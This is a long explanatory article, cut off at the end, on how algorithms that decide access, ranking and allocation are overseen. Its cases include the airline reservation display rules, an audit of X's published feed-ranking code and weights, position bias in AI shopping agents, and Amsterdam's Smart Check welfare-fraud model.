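# Overseeing algorithms that decide access, ranking and allocation at scale

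## What these systems decide and who tries to watch them

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of software to make decisions that a clerk, an editor or a dispatcher once made, such as whether to approve a loan, which story to put first or which driver gets the next job. Banks, social networks, welfare offices and electricity networks rely on it. Scholars who study its effects on society often speak of "algorithmic governance". The overview article *Algorithmic governance* uses the term for rule-based coordination between people through complex software. Some of these systems learn from huge stores of data, while others simply apply a fixed formula to a handful of numbers.

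### Access, ranking and allocation

An access decision lets a person or an item in or keeps it out, as when a bank approves or refuses a loan. Typically the bank's software gives each applicant a score and compares it with a threshold for approval. Ranking puts items or people in order, so that users see or choose some before others, as a search engine does with web pages. Allocation divides something scarce among those who want it. For example, a housing office may have forty flats for nine hundred applicants.

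Mistakes in access, allocation and ranking call for different repairs. A bank that wrongly refused a loan can still grant it, usually without disadvantaging other borrowers. A housing office that gave a flat to the wrong family has to take it back or find another for the family that should have had it. The harm from ranking is easy to miss because an item on the fourth page of results is still available, even though hardly anyone will look there.

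A food-delivery app can make all three kinds of decision for a single meal. Its software checks whether a courier's account is in good standing, and a suspended courier gets no work (access). It sets the order in which a customer sees restaurants (ranking). After she pays, it offers the job to one of several nearby couriers (allocation). Each decision has an objective, a quantity that the system's builders want to maximize or minimize. For dispatching couriers, that might be the average delivery time. Builders often care about something they cannot measure, so they use a proxy, a measurable stand-in. An app company that wants reliable couriers might count the share of offers each one accepts. A courier who turns down jobs on dangerous roads would then look unreliable and get fewer offers, and a poor proxy in allocation could also affect access if the courier lost the account.

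Cyber-physical systems use software to sense and control physical equipment, such as a power grid or a fleet of vehicles, and their decisions often take effect within seconds. When demand on a grid exceeds supply, automatic switches can cut power to some districts to keep the rest running. This is an allocation decision that nobody in the affected districts can contest in time. The utility also cannot return the lost hours of power afterwards, the way a social network can restore a post it removed by mistake. Most of the useful oversight therefore has to happen earlier, when engineers choose the settings.

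### Where the person stands

Engineers call a system "human in the loop" if a person must approve each decision, as when software makes a recommendation that takes effect only after a caseworker signs it. In a "human on the loop" system, a person supervises and can step in, like a control-room engineer who watches a network and takes over when something looks wrong. Many systems, such as spam filters, are "human out of the loop" and run without a person.

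Supervision is weaker than it sounds, because a supervisor watches the stream of decisions rather than the individual cases. Most supervised decisions are therefore fully automated, meaning that they take effect without anyone having looked at the case. Human review means that a person examines a single decision, before or after it takes effect, and has the power to change it. A suspended courier whose appeal reaches such a person gets human review, but only after the automated suspension has taken effect.

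A person's signature on a decision doesn't prove much either. According to *Algorithmic governance*, the simple contrast between humans in and out of the loop breaks down in close studies of how people work with software, and organisations and social norms constrain the human too. A caseworker who must write a justification only when she disagrees with the software has a strong reason to agree. The largest platforms also make too many decisions for people to approve most of them individually.

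### The airline screens of 1984

US regulators ran into many of these problems four decades ago, over the ranking of flights. From the mid-1970s, several airlines put terminals in travel agents' offices that listed many airlines' flights and let agents book them. American Airlines owned the largest system, Sabre. According to *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B* (1985), the Seventh Circuit's appeals ruling on the dispute that followed, agencies with 43 percent of the trade's revenue used Sabre, and agencies with another 27 percent used United's system.

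The owners biased the lists toward their own flights. The court explained one method with a hypothetical case. A customer wants to fly from Denver to New York at around noon. Frontier has a flight at 12:00 and United has an identical one at 12:25. United's system adds a "penalty" of 30 minutes to competitors' flights, so Frontier's counts as a 12:30 departure and United's is listed first. The screen still showed the true times, and a moderately alert agent would not be fooled. But it had room for only eight flights, and a few such methods could push a better flight onto the next screen, which the agent saw only after pressing a button. The court remarked that the advantage looked small but was apparently worth millions of dollars in extra fares.

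Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues recount in *Auditing Algorithms* (2014) that staff at American called this craft "screen science". The airline's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that displaying American's flights preferentially was the competitive reason for creating the system.

In July 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the airline industry's regulator, issued a rule against biased displays in computer reservation systems. The rule barred systems from using an airline's identity to select or order flights. It also set a minimum number of connecting airports that a system had to consider when it put together journeys with a change of plane. The Board did not expect the market to correct the bias. According to *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997), a later rule from the Department of Transportation, which took over the Board's powers,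 the Board reasoned that travel agents and their customers could neither prevent nor offset the bias, and that rival airlines had no leverage. Most agencies relied on a single system, so an airline that stayed out of it lost those bookings.

The appeals court upheld the rule, but it covered only each system's principal display, so some of the airlines that owned the systems got around it by building biased secondary displays. Dole (1985) announced in *Statement by Secretary of Transportation Elizabeth Hanford Dole on Computerized Reservation Systems* that United, American and TWA, which together held more than 80 percent of the market, would drop deliberate bias from their integrated displays. The Department added a ban on biased secondary displays to the rules in 1992.

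Ranking criteria that didn't name an airline were harder to deal with. United's system, Apollo, favoured connections within one airline over connections between two, and it counted partners flying under United's code as part of United. At Denver, it therefore ranked a partner's turboprop flight connecting to a United flight above a Frontier jet connecting to the same United flight. Apollo also gave heavy weight to departing close to the requested time. This helped airlines like United that ran their traffic through hubs, and it pushed convenient one-stop flights on Alaska Airlines and Midwest Express far down the list. In 1997 the Department of Transportation responded with two more rules. Every system had to offer one display without the preference for same-airline connections, and every display had to either give real weight to total travel time or favour flights without a change of plane.

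So a ban on one input (the airline's name) had left much of the bias in place, and the regulator found the rest by looking at screens after disadvantaged airlines complained. The systems' owners also had to give anyone who asked the ranking criteria, the weight of each criterion and the programmers' specifications for the algorithm. This requirement appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Airline Computer Reservations Systems* (2004), and Sandvig and colleagues date it to 1984. The Department ended these regulations with a final rule in the Federal Register (2004). Their current successor, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Airline Information Systems* (2016), is milder. It lets a flight-search site favour particular airlines if a notice at the top of each results page discloses this, but the flights that best fit the user's search criteria must still come first.

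### What disclosure can cure

A programmer could write down an airline's ranking formula, and a competitor's programmer could read it. Many later systems are opaque, meaning that people cannot tell how or why they decided as they did. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell traced this opacity to three sources. The first is deliberate secrecy, where a company or public body withholds the workings to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming the system. The second is lack of technical knowledge, since most people cannot read code. The third is the scale and complexity of learned models. Training adjusts a great many numbers inside such a model until its outputs fit the data, but nobody writes down the resulting rule, so even the model's engineers may be unable to explain a particular decision.

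Disclosure removes secrecy, but it helps with the lack of technical knowledge only if someone who can read the material explains it to those who cannot. A travel agent in 1990 would have learned little from Sabre's specifications, though a rival airline's engineers would have learned a good deal. Disclosure helps least with the complexity of learned models, because even a reader who has the complete model will find it as hard to understand as its engineers do, although the reader can at least run experiments on it. Publishing code, as the social network X has done for the ranking of its feed, may therefore address only some of Burrell's three problems.

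*Algorithmic governance* also cautions against overvaluing access to code, but it notes that officials who automate a policy have to spell out assumptions that used to stay in caseworkers' heads. Once the code is public, people can argue about those assumptions. Disputes over software that scored unemployed people in Austria and Poland brought such assumptions into the open.

### Four parties who might watch

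The operator, meaning the company or public body that runs the system, sees the most. It has the code, the data, logs of past decisions and the results of its own experiments. But it can't see everything; a bank, for example, never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The operator also has the least reason to look for problems, as Crandall's testimony suggests.

A regulator can examine the information that the law entitles it to demand and its staff can process, which can be a lot. When American Airlines asked for limits on other reservation systems' use of total travel time in ranking flights, the Department of Transportation could point to internal documents showing that this criterion tended to move American's own flights down the screen. But regulators usually start with a complaint, so they act after the harm has occurred.

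Outside researchers normally see only what any user sees. They can do outside testing, which means inferring how a system behaves from its inputs and outputs, without access to its code or data. Sandvig and colleagues argue that a few trial searches are not enough, because many systems tailor their results to each user and a harmful pattern may show up only in statistics over many cases.

An affected person sees only her own case, and often only the outcome. A courier knows which jobs the app offered him but not which jobs went to others, so he cannot tell whether the app is penalizing him or the evening is just quiet. Some affected people see even less. Sandvig and colleagues describe searches from around 2010 in which Google placed its own health service first for health-related queries. This disadvantaged competing health sites, but the people searching may have been content and had no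 reason to complain on those sites' behalf.

The most ambitious attempt to widen these views is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has two tiers, as Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act*. National authorities enforce general duties for online platforms of every size, while the European Commission enforces much heavier duties for very large platforms and can fine those that break them. A very large platform is a platform or search engine that the Commission has designated because it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. It must assess and reduce systemic risks (harms to society or to rights that arise from its design or use), undergo independent audits, explain its algorithms to regulators and open data to researchers. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, along with the platforms Reddit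 and Roblox. All three have until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. They bring the number of designated services to 28, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations with ChatGPT involve no web search. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write that it is unsettled whether the heavier duties cover those conversations too, but they see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

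### Why the power needs justifying

Overseeing these systems presupposes that their operators owe somebody an account of what they do. The philosopher Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, argues that they do. People increasingly deal with one another through what Lazar calls algorithmic intermediaries, such as search engines, marketplaces and social networks. These services monitor people's dealings and reshape them as they happen, so the companies that control them exercise a kind of governing power. Lazar thinks companies can exercise that power properly if it serves justified ends, follows legitimate procedures, and is held by those with the authority to use it. A delivery company might meet the first condition, because delivering meals quickly is worthwhile, but fail the second if it suspends couriers without giving a reason. Even if its procedures were impeccable, a courier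 could still question its authority to set the terms of work for a whole city's riders.

Human gatekeepers discriminated too. A loan officer could turn a man down for his accent and write "insufficient income" on the form. *Algorithmic governance* acknowledges that discrimination is older than software and that the classifications by race, class and gender in these systems come from the society around them. But it adds that the systems, once they are running, routinely amplify the inequalities built into them.

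The reply is right that the software should be compared with the actual clerk it replaced, not an ideal one. But this does not answer Lazar, because the clerk's power needed justifying too. Also, one officer's prejudice hurt the people who came to his desk, who might have been approved at another branch, whereas a scoring rule shared by every branch gives the same refusal everywhere. That uniformity also makes the software easier to examine. In the 1970s, economists at the US housing department developed field experiments to detect racial discrimination in housing. These could estimate how common discrimination was among landlords but proved little about any particular one. Sandvig and colleagues point out that researchers studying a platform can experiment directly on the system that makes the decisions.

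## Tracing how a feed is ranked

X is the only major social network that has published parts of the code that ranks its feed, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Outsiders can read some of the system as well as experiment on it. The code produces the For You timeline, the default feed in the app. Thousands of posts compete for a few dozen places there, so the ranking also allocates visibility among the people who post. Posters can't easily observe this allocation. If someone's posts reach half as many people as last month, the cause may be a change in the software or just less interesting posts.

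Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, audited the version of the code that X released in September 2025. They followed a single reply through the system. Its author pays for X's blue checkmark, and the viewer it was scored for does not follow that author.

### From 1,700 candidates to a timeline

When the viewer opens the app, X's software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts she follows. The rest, including the reply, come from about 35 sources that use models of users' interests and interactions to find posts from other accounts.

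Filters then discard duplicates, posts she has already seen and anything older than 48 hours, however much she would have enjoyed it. These are access decisions, although they happen within a ranking system.

The software attaches information, called features, to each surviving candidate. For the reply, these include the author's checkmark and a score for how closely the post matches the viewer's interests. They also include labels from Grok, X's large language model, if X has switched them on. All of these features come from services outside the published code.

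Next, a ranking model called Navi predicts the probability of 15 kinds of engagement with each post, such as the viewer liking, replying to or reposting it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and multiplies the sum by rescoring factors. By default, one factor cuts the score of any post from an account the viewer doesn't follow by 25%, and another does the same to any reply.

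After scoring, four more filters can remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Finally, a mixing stage inserts about twenty other modules, such as advertisements and suggested accounts, at fixed positions among the ranked posts.

### The score

The scoring step fits on one line:

score = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅) × f₁ × f₂ × …

Each p is the predicted probability that this viewer will take a particular action, each w is the weight for that action, and each f is a rescoring factor.

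The September 2025 release has no usable weights, so a worked example has to use old ones. In 2023, shortly after X (then called Twitter) first published its code, readers found a document giving a reply 27 times the weight of a like. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* gives the figure as 27 retweets. But *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* lists weights of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, so a reply is worth 27 likes, and Bekavac and Mayer give the same figure. The example uses these outdated weights only to show the arithmetic.

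Suppose a like counts 1 and a reply counts 27, and ignore all other actions. Post A comes from an account the viewer follows. The model gives it a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply, so its score is 0.10 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.37. Post B has a 0.05 chance of a like and a 0.03 chance of a reply, so its score is 0.05 + 27 × 0.03 = 0.86. If B is itself a reply from an account the viewer does not follow, both default factors of 0.75 apply, and its score falls to 0.86 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.48. B still ranks above A, although the viewer is twice as likely to like A.

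### How the auditors read the code

The release is about 615,000 lines long. Reading it in order would be impractical and would miss much of what determines the feed, because X sets many of the important values outside the code. Bekavac and Mayer therefore started where the software assembles the finished timeline and traced each decision back until they either found its origin in the release or reached something outside it. They used X's help pages and posts by its staff to decide which components to look for, but relied only on the code for claims about what the code does.

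They also checked whether the system that serves the timeline could reach each component. X had left three older pipelines from 2023 in the release, although nothing in the 2025 product calls them. The files contain 36 references to settings that no longer exist, including one that exempted posts by verified authors from a requirement that other posts had to meet. An auditor who skipped the check could easily have reported that exemption as still in effect. The check establishes only what the released code would run, which may differ from what X runs.

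Bekavac and Mayer then sorted the components into four tiers by how much an outsider can learn about them.

| Tier | What an outsider can learn | Example in X's code |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | Everything the component does | The 48-hour age limit |
| Parameter-dependent | What it does, but not how strongly | The 0.75 factor for accounts the viewer doesn't follow, which X can override |
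| Interface only | Which signals it returns, but not how it arrives at them | Grok's labels |
| Opaque | Its name | An internal table of "evergreen" posts |

The age limit is about the most consequential part that can be fully inspected. The components that decide which posts to remove and how to order the rest are mostly in the "interface only" and "opaque" tiers.

The audit's main result is a list of 13 dead-ends, places where working code depends on something that X did not publish. Two are ranking models, Navi and an alternative called Phoenix that the code leaves switched off. Three concern how Grok produces its labels, what the labels mean, and which topic each of its category numbers refers to. Others are the settings behind an account-reputation score, the service that scores shared interests, the process that assigns checkmarks other than the blue one, and the entire product behind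 a video carousel. X also withheld the live values of the ranking weights and the switches that turn several components on or off.

The remaining two dead ends concern "evergreen" posts and videos, which X selects for extra routes into the candidate pool. One of these routes crosses national borders. The routes are off by default in the release, and outsiders cannot tell whether X has turned them on or how it chooses the posts and videos. If the routes are on, X is allocating visibility through a list that neither users nor outside auditors can see.

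### Why the weights matter most

All 30 weights in the release are set to 0.0, so with the published values every post would score zero. The system loads the real values from X's own configuration when it runs, and they can differ between groups of users in an experiment. The permitted ranges don't help much, since 22 of the weights can take any value from −10,000 to 10,000. For most actions, an outsider cannot be sure whether the action counts for a post or against it.

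In the worked example, post B stays ahead of post A after its two discounts only if a reply counts more than about 10.5 times as much as a like. B comes first when the ratio is 27, and A comes first when it is 5. The code and predictions are the same in both cases, so an auditor who had the whole system except for these weights couldn't tell which post the viewer would see first.

The missing weights seem to matter more than the missing ranking model, even though there is nothing to weight without the model's predictions. X can check those predictions against what users go on to do, and it has its own reasons for wanting them to be accurate. The weights, however, are choices about which behaviour to encourage. Together they are the closest thing in the system to a written objective, and Bekavac and Mayer list what the system tries to maximize among the questions that can't be answered from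 the release.

X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, has given an example of such a choice going wrong. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, he wrote that the reply prediction had been the largest cause of people seeing "ragebait", posts designed to make them angry. The system counted angry replies like any others, so it showed people more of these posts. In the previous section's terms, replies were a poor proxy for interest. The remedy was to change how much a predicted reply counted in the ranking, because nothing was wrong with the prediction itself.

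### The newer code of 2026

The audited release is no longer the newest. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that on 10 January 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, promised to publish a new algorithm within seven days and to repeat this every four weeks with notes on what had changed. The code appeared on 20 January in a separate repository under xAI's name, the developer of Grok. xAI's introduction, *X For You Feed Algorithm*, describes the code as the core system behind the For You feed. Larger updates followed in May and on 13 August.

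Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse this rewritten code. They had started work before it came out, and X's help pages still pointed to the older repository. Their findings about the September 2025 release still hold, but X may since have retired some or all of what they describe.

The August update filled the most important gap. It made the published code 10 to 15 times larger and included the weights, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The new model predicts about sixty things for each post, compared with Navi's 15. Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), a marketing agency's guide to the release, lists the main weights. Here is a selection:

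| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copies the link to share it | 20 |
| Replies | 5 |
| Follows the author | 4 |
| Reposts | 1 |
| Likes | 0.5 |
| Clicks on the author's profile | 0 |
| Blocks the author | −31.2 |
| Marks the post "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mutes the author | −58.8 |
| Reports the post | −234 |

With these weights, post A from the earlier example scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.10, and post B scores 0.175. The new code applies the 0.75 discount only once to a reply from a stranger, which lowers B to about 0.13, still above A. If the model also estimates a 3 in 10,000 chance that the viewer will report B, a probability far too small for anyone to notice in daily use, that subtracts 0.07 before the discount. B then falls to about 0.08 and ranks below A.

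Users soon worked out that 234 is 468 times 0.5, and the claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walkthrough of the August code, explains that this is wrong because the weights multiply the predicted probability that a particular viewer will act, not the number of people who have already acted. According to a comment in the code, the weights also account for how common each action is, since a rare action needs a large weight to have any influence.

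This makes it harder to read the weights as a statement of what X wants. Suppose that viewers like one post in 20 and report one in 20,000. Then likes add 0.025 to the average score and reports subtract about 0.012, so likes have roughly twice the effect even though reports have a much larger weight. An auditor needs typical probabilities as well as weights to see what the system rewards. The release is still useful because it lets outsiders check claims by X's staff. Bier said that X had given the reply prediction a "15x boost" on friends' posts. What looks like the same change in the code adds 15 to a weight of 5 for original posts between people who follow each other, which makes the weight four times as large, not 15 times.

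Several of the published rules spread exposure among authors and have little to do with predicting what a viewer will enjoy. If several posts by one author are candidates for the feed, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 percent, the third about 44 percent, and so on down to a floor of 25 percent. The software can also raise one post to around fifteenth place in the feed if its author has fewer than 1,000 followers and the post has fewer than 1,000 views.

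The code also shows that a post's visibility depends on the viewer. Separate rules determine whether X may show a post at all, and the software skips 26 of these checks if the viewer follows the author. Some of the stricter checks use classifiers tuned to catch as much spam as possible, which also causes more false alarms. A harmless post can therefore disappear from strangers' feeds while the author's followers, the people most likely to tell her about a problem, still see it.

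Published ranking weights become outdated because platforms adjust them often. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* observed that Twitter changed the weights file soon after releasing its code in 2023. Musk said that year that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, yet Bekavac and Mayer count only two substantive updates to the original repository since its first release. They recommend that X publish new versions as the running system changes. An auditor could then at least tell what date each finding applies to.

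Outsiders also cannot confirm that the published code is the code X runs. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase after a security review and to invite third parties to check that it matches the running system. The August release did not include everything he had promised. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the repository, lists the live ranking model's trained values, Grok's instructions and the advertising auction among the parts X withheld.

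### When a model makes the judgement

In March 2023, X's code multiplied the scores of authors who paid for a blue checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. Anyone who found that line could object to it. By September 2025, X had removed the explicit boost and made the checkmark one of the features that Navi uses for its predictions. The trained model may give it a large influence, a small one or none, so the code no longer shows how much the checkmark matters. Bekavac and Mayer suggest testing this directly by scoring matched posts with the checkmark switched on and off, which requires access to the model.

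Language models take this further, because they also make judgements that programmers used to build into visible classifiers. When X switches the feature on, Grok attaches 13 annotations to every post in the pipeline, including whether it is spam, whether it is low quality and how much it resembles "slop". Anyone can read the filter that removes posts Grok has labelled as spam, but the release doesn't define spam, so outsiders can't see how Grok decides which posts get the label.

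The label's name is a poor guide to that judgement. Bekavac and Mayer point to leaked files from Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, in which a "safety blocklist" included the websites of The New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press. X has started showing some users the labels on their own accounts and posts, according to Social Media Today. A user who finds "spam" there will know why few people saw her post, but not what made it count as spam.

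Publishing Grok's instructions and trained values would help, though less than it would for an ordinary classifier. A language model can give different answers when it processes the same post twice. X's software stores each post's labels and reuses them, so an auditor who reran the model could get a different label from the one that affected the feed. To reconstruct a decision, the auditor would need the stored label as well.

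One of the 13 annotations records a post's political inclination, with values including left, right and neutral. According to a comment in the code, it is used only for measurement and does not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release to contradict this, which is a point in favour of publishing code. However, the software can log how many left- and right-labelled posts it showed each user. The logging is off by default, and the code does not show whether X has turned it on or what it would do with the records.

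Even a system without political labels can have a political slant. In the 2026 code, a model based on Grok's design, trained on what users responded to in the past, predicts engagement. A researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) argues that populist and right-wing posters attract a disproportionate share of such responses through insults and outrage. On this view, Musk does not need to tell programmers to favour anyone, because the model has already learned that anger keeps people on the platform. The argument is plausible, but testing it would take experiments on what users actually see, not just a reading of the code.

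### The case for withholding code

Platforms keep ranking code private mainly because it may contain trade secrets and because people who know the rules can get around them. Bekavac and Mayer accept that these reasons explain some of the gaps they found. But the reasons justify some omissions much better than others.

Trade secrecy is a fair reason to withhold a trained ranking model, which is expensive to build and useful to competitors, but a weak reason to withhold the weights given to actions such as replies. A rival that learns that X gives replies a weight of 5 still lacks X's model, its users and their histories. X seems to have reached a similar view, since it published the weights in August. Competitors also seem unlikely to profit from knowing how X decides that a video is "evergreen".

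The worry about gaming is more reasonable. Within days of the August release, Foreground Digital was advising its readers to write posts that people would forward, because copying a link had the highest positive weight. This is mild gaming, and it might even improve the feed. Buying fake likes helps less under this formula than one might expect, because the formula uses predictions about a particular viewer and doesn't count likes. Fake likes could still affect the feed through X's training data.

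Secrecy does most to stop spammers when it covers thresholds. If a spammer knows the exact score at which X removes a post, he can reword an advertisement until it falls just short. X hid several such cutoffs in the August code by replacing them with 9.99, which seems sensible. US airline reservation systems had to disclose their ranking weights for about two decades, but an airline has far fewer ways to disguise a flight than a spammer has to disguise an advertisement.

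None of this justifies hiding the cutoffs from everyone, because a regulator or an approved researcher could inspect them in confidence, as EU law partly provides, without revealing them to spammers. X alone now decides which omissions are necessary, and outsiders cannot check whether it is right, as Bekavac and Mayer note. The two researchers treat their 13 dead-ends as a list of things to request.

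### When the viewer is software

People scroll down a feed from the top and stop after a while, so high positions are valuable. An AI shopping agent, which chooses and buys products for a customer, can take in a whole page of offers at once, so one might expect the order not to matter to it.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes a controlled experiment on a mock shopping page. For each product category, the researchers generated 500 versions of a page with eight products in random positions. They also randomly added tags such as "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and a low-stock warning, and varied prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. The changes were large enough to influence a choice but too small to change the market the page represented.

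Each product's place on the page is random, so product quality cannot explain why an agent prefers a certain place. An agent that ignored position would choose from each of the eight places about 62 times in 500 trials, and chance would rarely move that count by more than 15. The agents did favor some places over others, but which ones they favored depended on the underlying model, so no single place was best for all of them.

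If AI agents favor different positions on a page, a regulator would have trouble repeating the airline rules. Those rules could require the best flight to come first because every travel agent read the screen from the top. On a page that several AI agents read, a shop could put the best offer in the top left corner and still steer some of them elsewhere. A regulator would have to run the shuffling experiment for each model, and again whenever a developer released a new one.

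## Tracing who gets credit, benefits, care and work

On X, a slightly wrong prediction usually moves a post by a place or two. A small error can matter more at a bank that applies a threshold to its predictions, because two applicants with almost the same score can get opposite answers. Welfare offices and hospitals use thresholds too. A ride-hailing company instead has to decide which driver gets which passenger and what to pay for the trip.

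### From a score to a yes or no

Suppose a bank earns €500 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses €4,500 on one that ends in default. If p is the probability of default, the bank's expected profit is 500 × (1 − p) − 4,500 × p. This is positive when p is below 10 percent, so a bank that cares only about profit would set its threshold there. At a threshold of 5 percent, it would lose less to defaults, but it would turn away every applicant with a risk between 5 and 10 percent, at least nine in ten of whom would have repaid.

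The model estimates p. It can't tell the bank where to put the threshold, because that depends on how much each kind of mistake costs and who bears it. The sum above counts only the bank's money. A shopkeeper who needs the loan to restock before Christmas may lose far more than €500 through a wrongful refusal. (In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it.)

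Thresholds are harder to judge when the thing the system looks for is rare. A fraud check might cover 1,000,000 welfare claimants, 1 percent of whom are committing fraud. If it flags 90 percent of the 10,000 fraudulent claimants and 5 percent of the 990,000 honest ones, it produces 9,000 correct flags and 49,500 false alarms, so only about 15 percent of its flags are correct.

This happens because the base rate, the share of all claimants who are committing fraud, is low. There are 99 honest claimants for every fraudulent one, so even a small error rate among them produces many false flags. If 10 percent of claimants were committing fraud, about two-thirds of the same check's flags would be correct. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because the check classifies 95 percent of claimants correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would be correct for 99 percent.

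The agency could raise the threshold. Suppose that the check then catches 70 percent of the fraud and raises false alarms for 1 percent of honest claimants:

| | Fraudulent claimants flagged | Honest claimants flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| Higher threshold | 7,000 | 9,900 | 41% |

The agency misses 2,000 more fraudulent claims and spares 39,600 honest people an investigation. Whether that is a good trade depends largely on what an investigation is like.

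### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, investigators can demand a welfare applicant's bank statements, summon her to city hall or visit her home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model meant to replace the caseworkers who choose which applications to investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations.

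The Dutch government resigned in 2021 after wrongly accusing nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm's risk profiles. So Amsterdam was careful to choose a type of model whose calculations people can follow. It limited the model to 15 factors, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. Flagged applications were investigated, never automatically rejected. The city listed the project in the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, and before going live it tested the model on past applications, with no consequences for the applicants. It also measured the bias of its caseworkers, which few agencies do.

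The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved Smart Check, but the Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients, did not. Its objections led the city to drop some of the factors, including age, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment. It wrote that the algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The council had a point about base rates, since with 3 percent fraud, the lower-threshold check in the example above would be right about 36 percent of the time. However, Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, which are more common.

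To test for bias, the city had to decide what to measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants that it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
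| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants came off worse on every measure except the share of flags that were wrong. The measures disagree because the base rates differed. The percentages imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants in the data really were "investigation worthy", in the investigators' judgement, against 47 percent of the Dutch ones. Write b for a group's base rate, w for the share of flags that are wrong and d for the share of worthy cases that the model detects. Then:

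share of blameless applicants flagged = b/(1 − b) × w/(1 − w) × d

If b differs between two groups while w and d are the same, the left-hand side has to differ too, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly. Engineers can sometimes improve a poor model on every measure of bias, although Lighthouse Reports writes that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. But they can't equalise all the measures, so someone has to choose which to equalise. Amsterdam chose the share of each group that the model flagged wrongly, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

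By that standard, the original model treated non-Dutch applicants 30 percent worse than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as badly as those with a Western one. The caseworkers were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data. It gave cases worth investigating less weight if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if the applicant had a Western one, and did the reverse for blameless cases. This nearly eliminated the gap by nationality. In internal tests, the model was also 20 percent more accurate than the caseworkers.

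Then the city used the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding the right ones. The bias also returned in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22 percent more likely than men. Lighthouse Reports also found a bias against parents, which the city hadn't looked for and the reweighting had made worse.

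The city's threshold, a score of 0.56, was probably part of the reason for the failure. The model had learned from 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which had found something. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. Suppose that 7 percent of new applications deserved an investigation. Unless someone adjusted for the difference, a model trained on an even mixture would give a score of 0.56 to an application with about a 9 percent chance of deserving one. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low, and says that raising it would have been easy.

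The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men, a 22 percent gap would mean 98 women wrongly flagged against 80 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. Lighthouse Reports calls the gap by nationality substantial, so chance is a less likely explanation there. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing and conceded that the city could not definitely say the model wasn't discriminating.

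Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot with "enormous bias". The city estimated the cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thinks no correction could have worked, because equalising errors between migrants and others could still leave the model unfair to migrant women, then to migrant women in certain postcodes, and so on. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, replies that the same is true of the caseworkers, whose biased process the city went back to. Both are right, so bias alone can't settle whether to use the model. The better reason to stop was that Smart Check had failed at its purpose. It sent more people to investigators and found errors no more often, so it wouldn't be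 worth using even if it spread the harm evenly.

### When cost stands in for need

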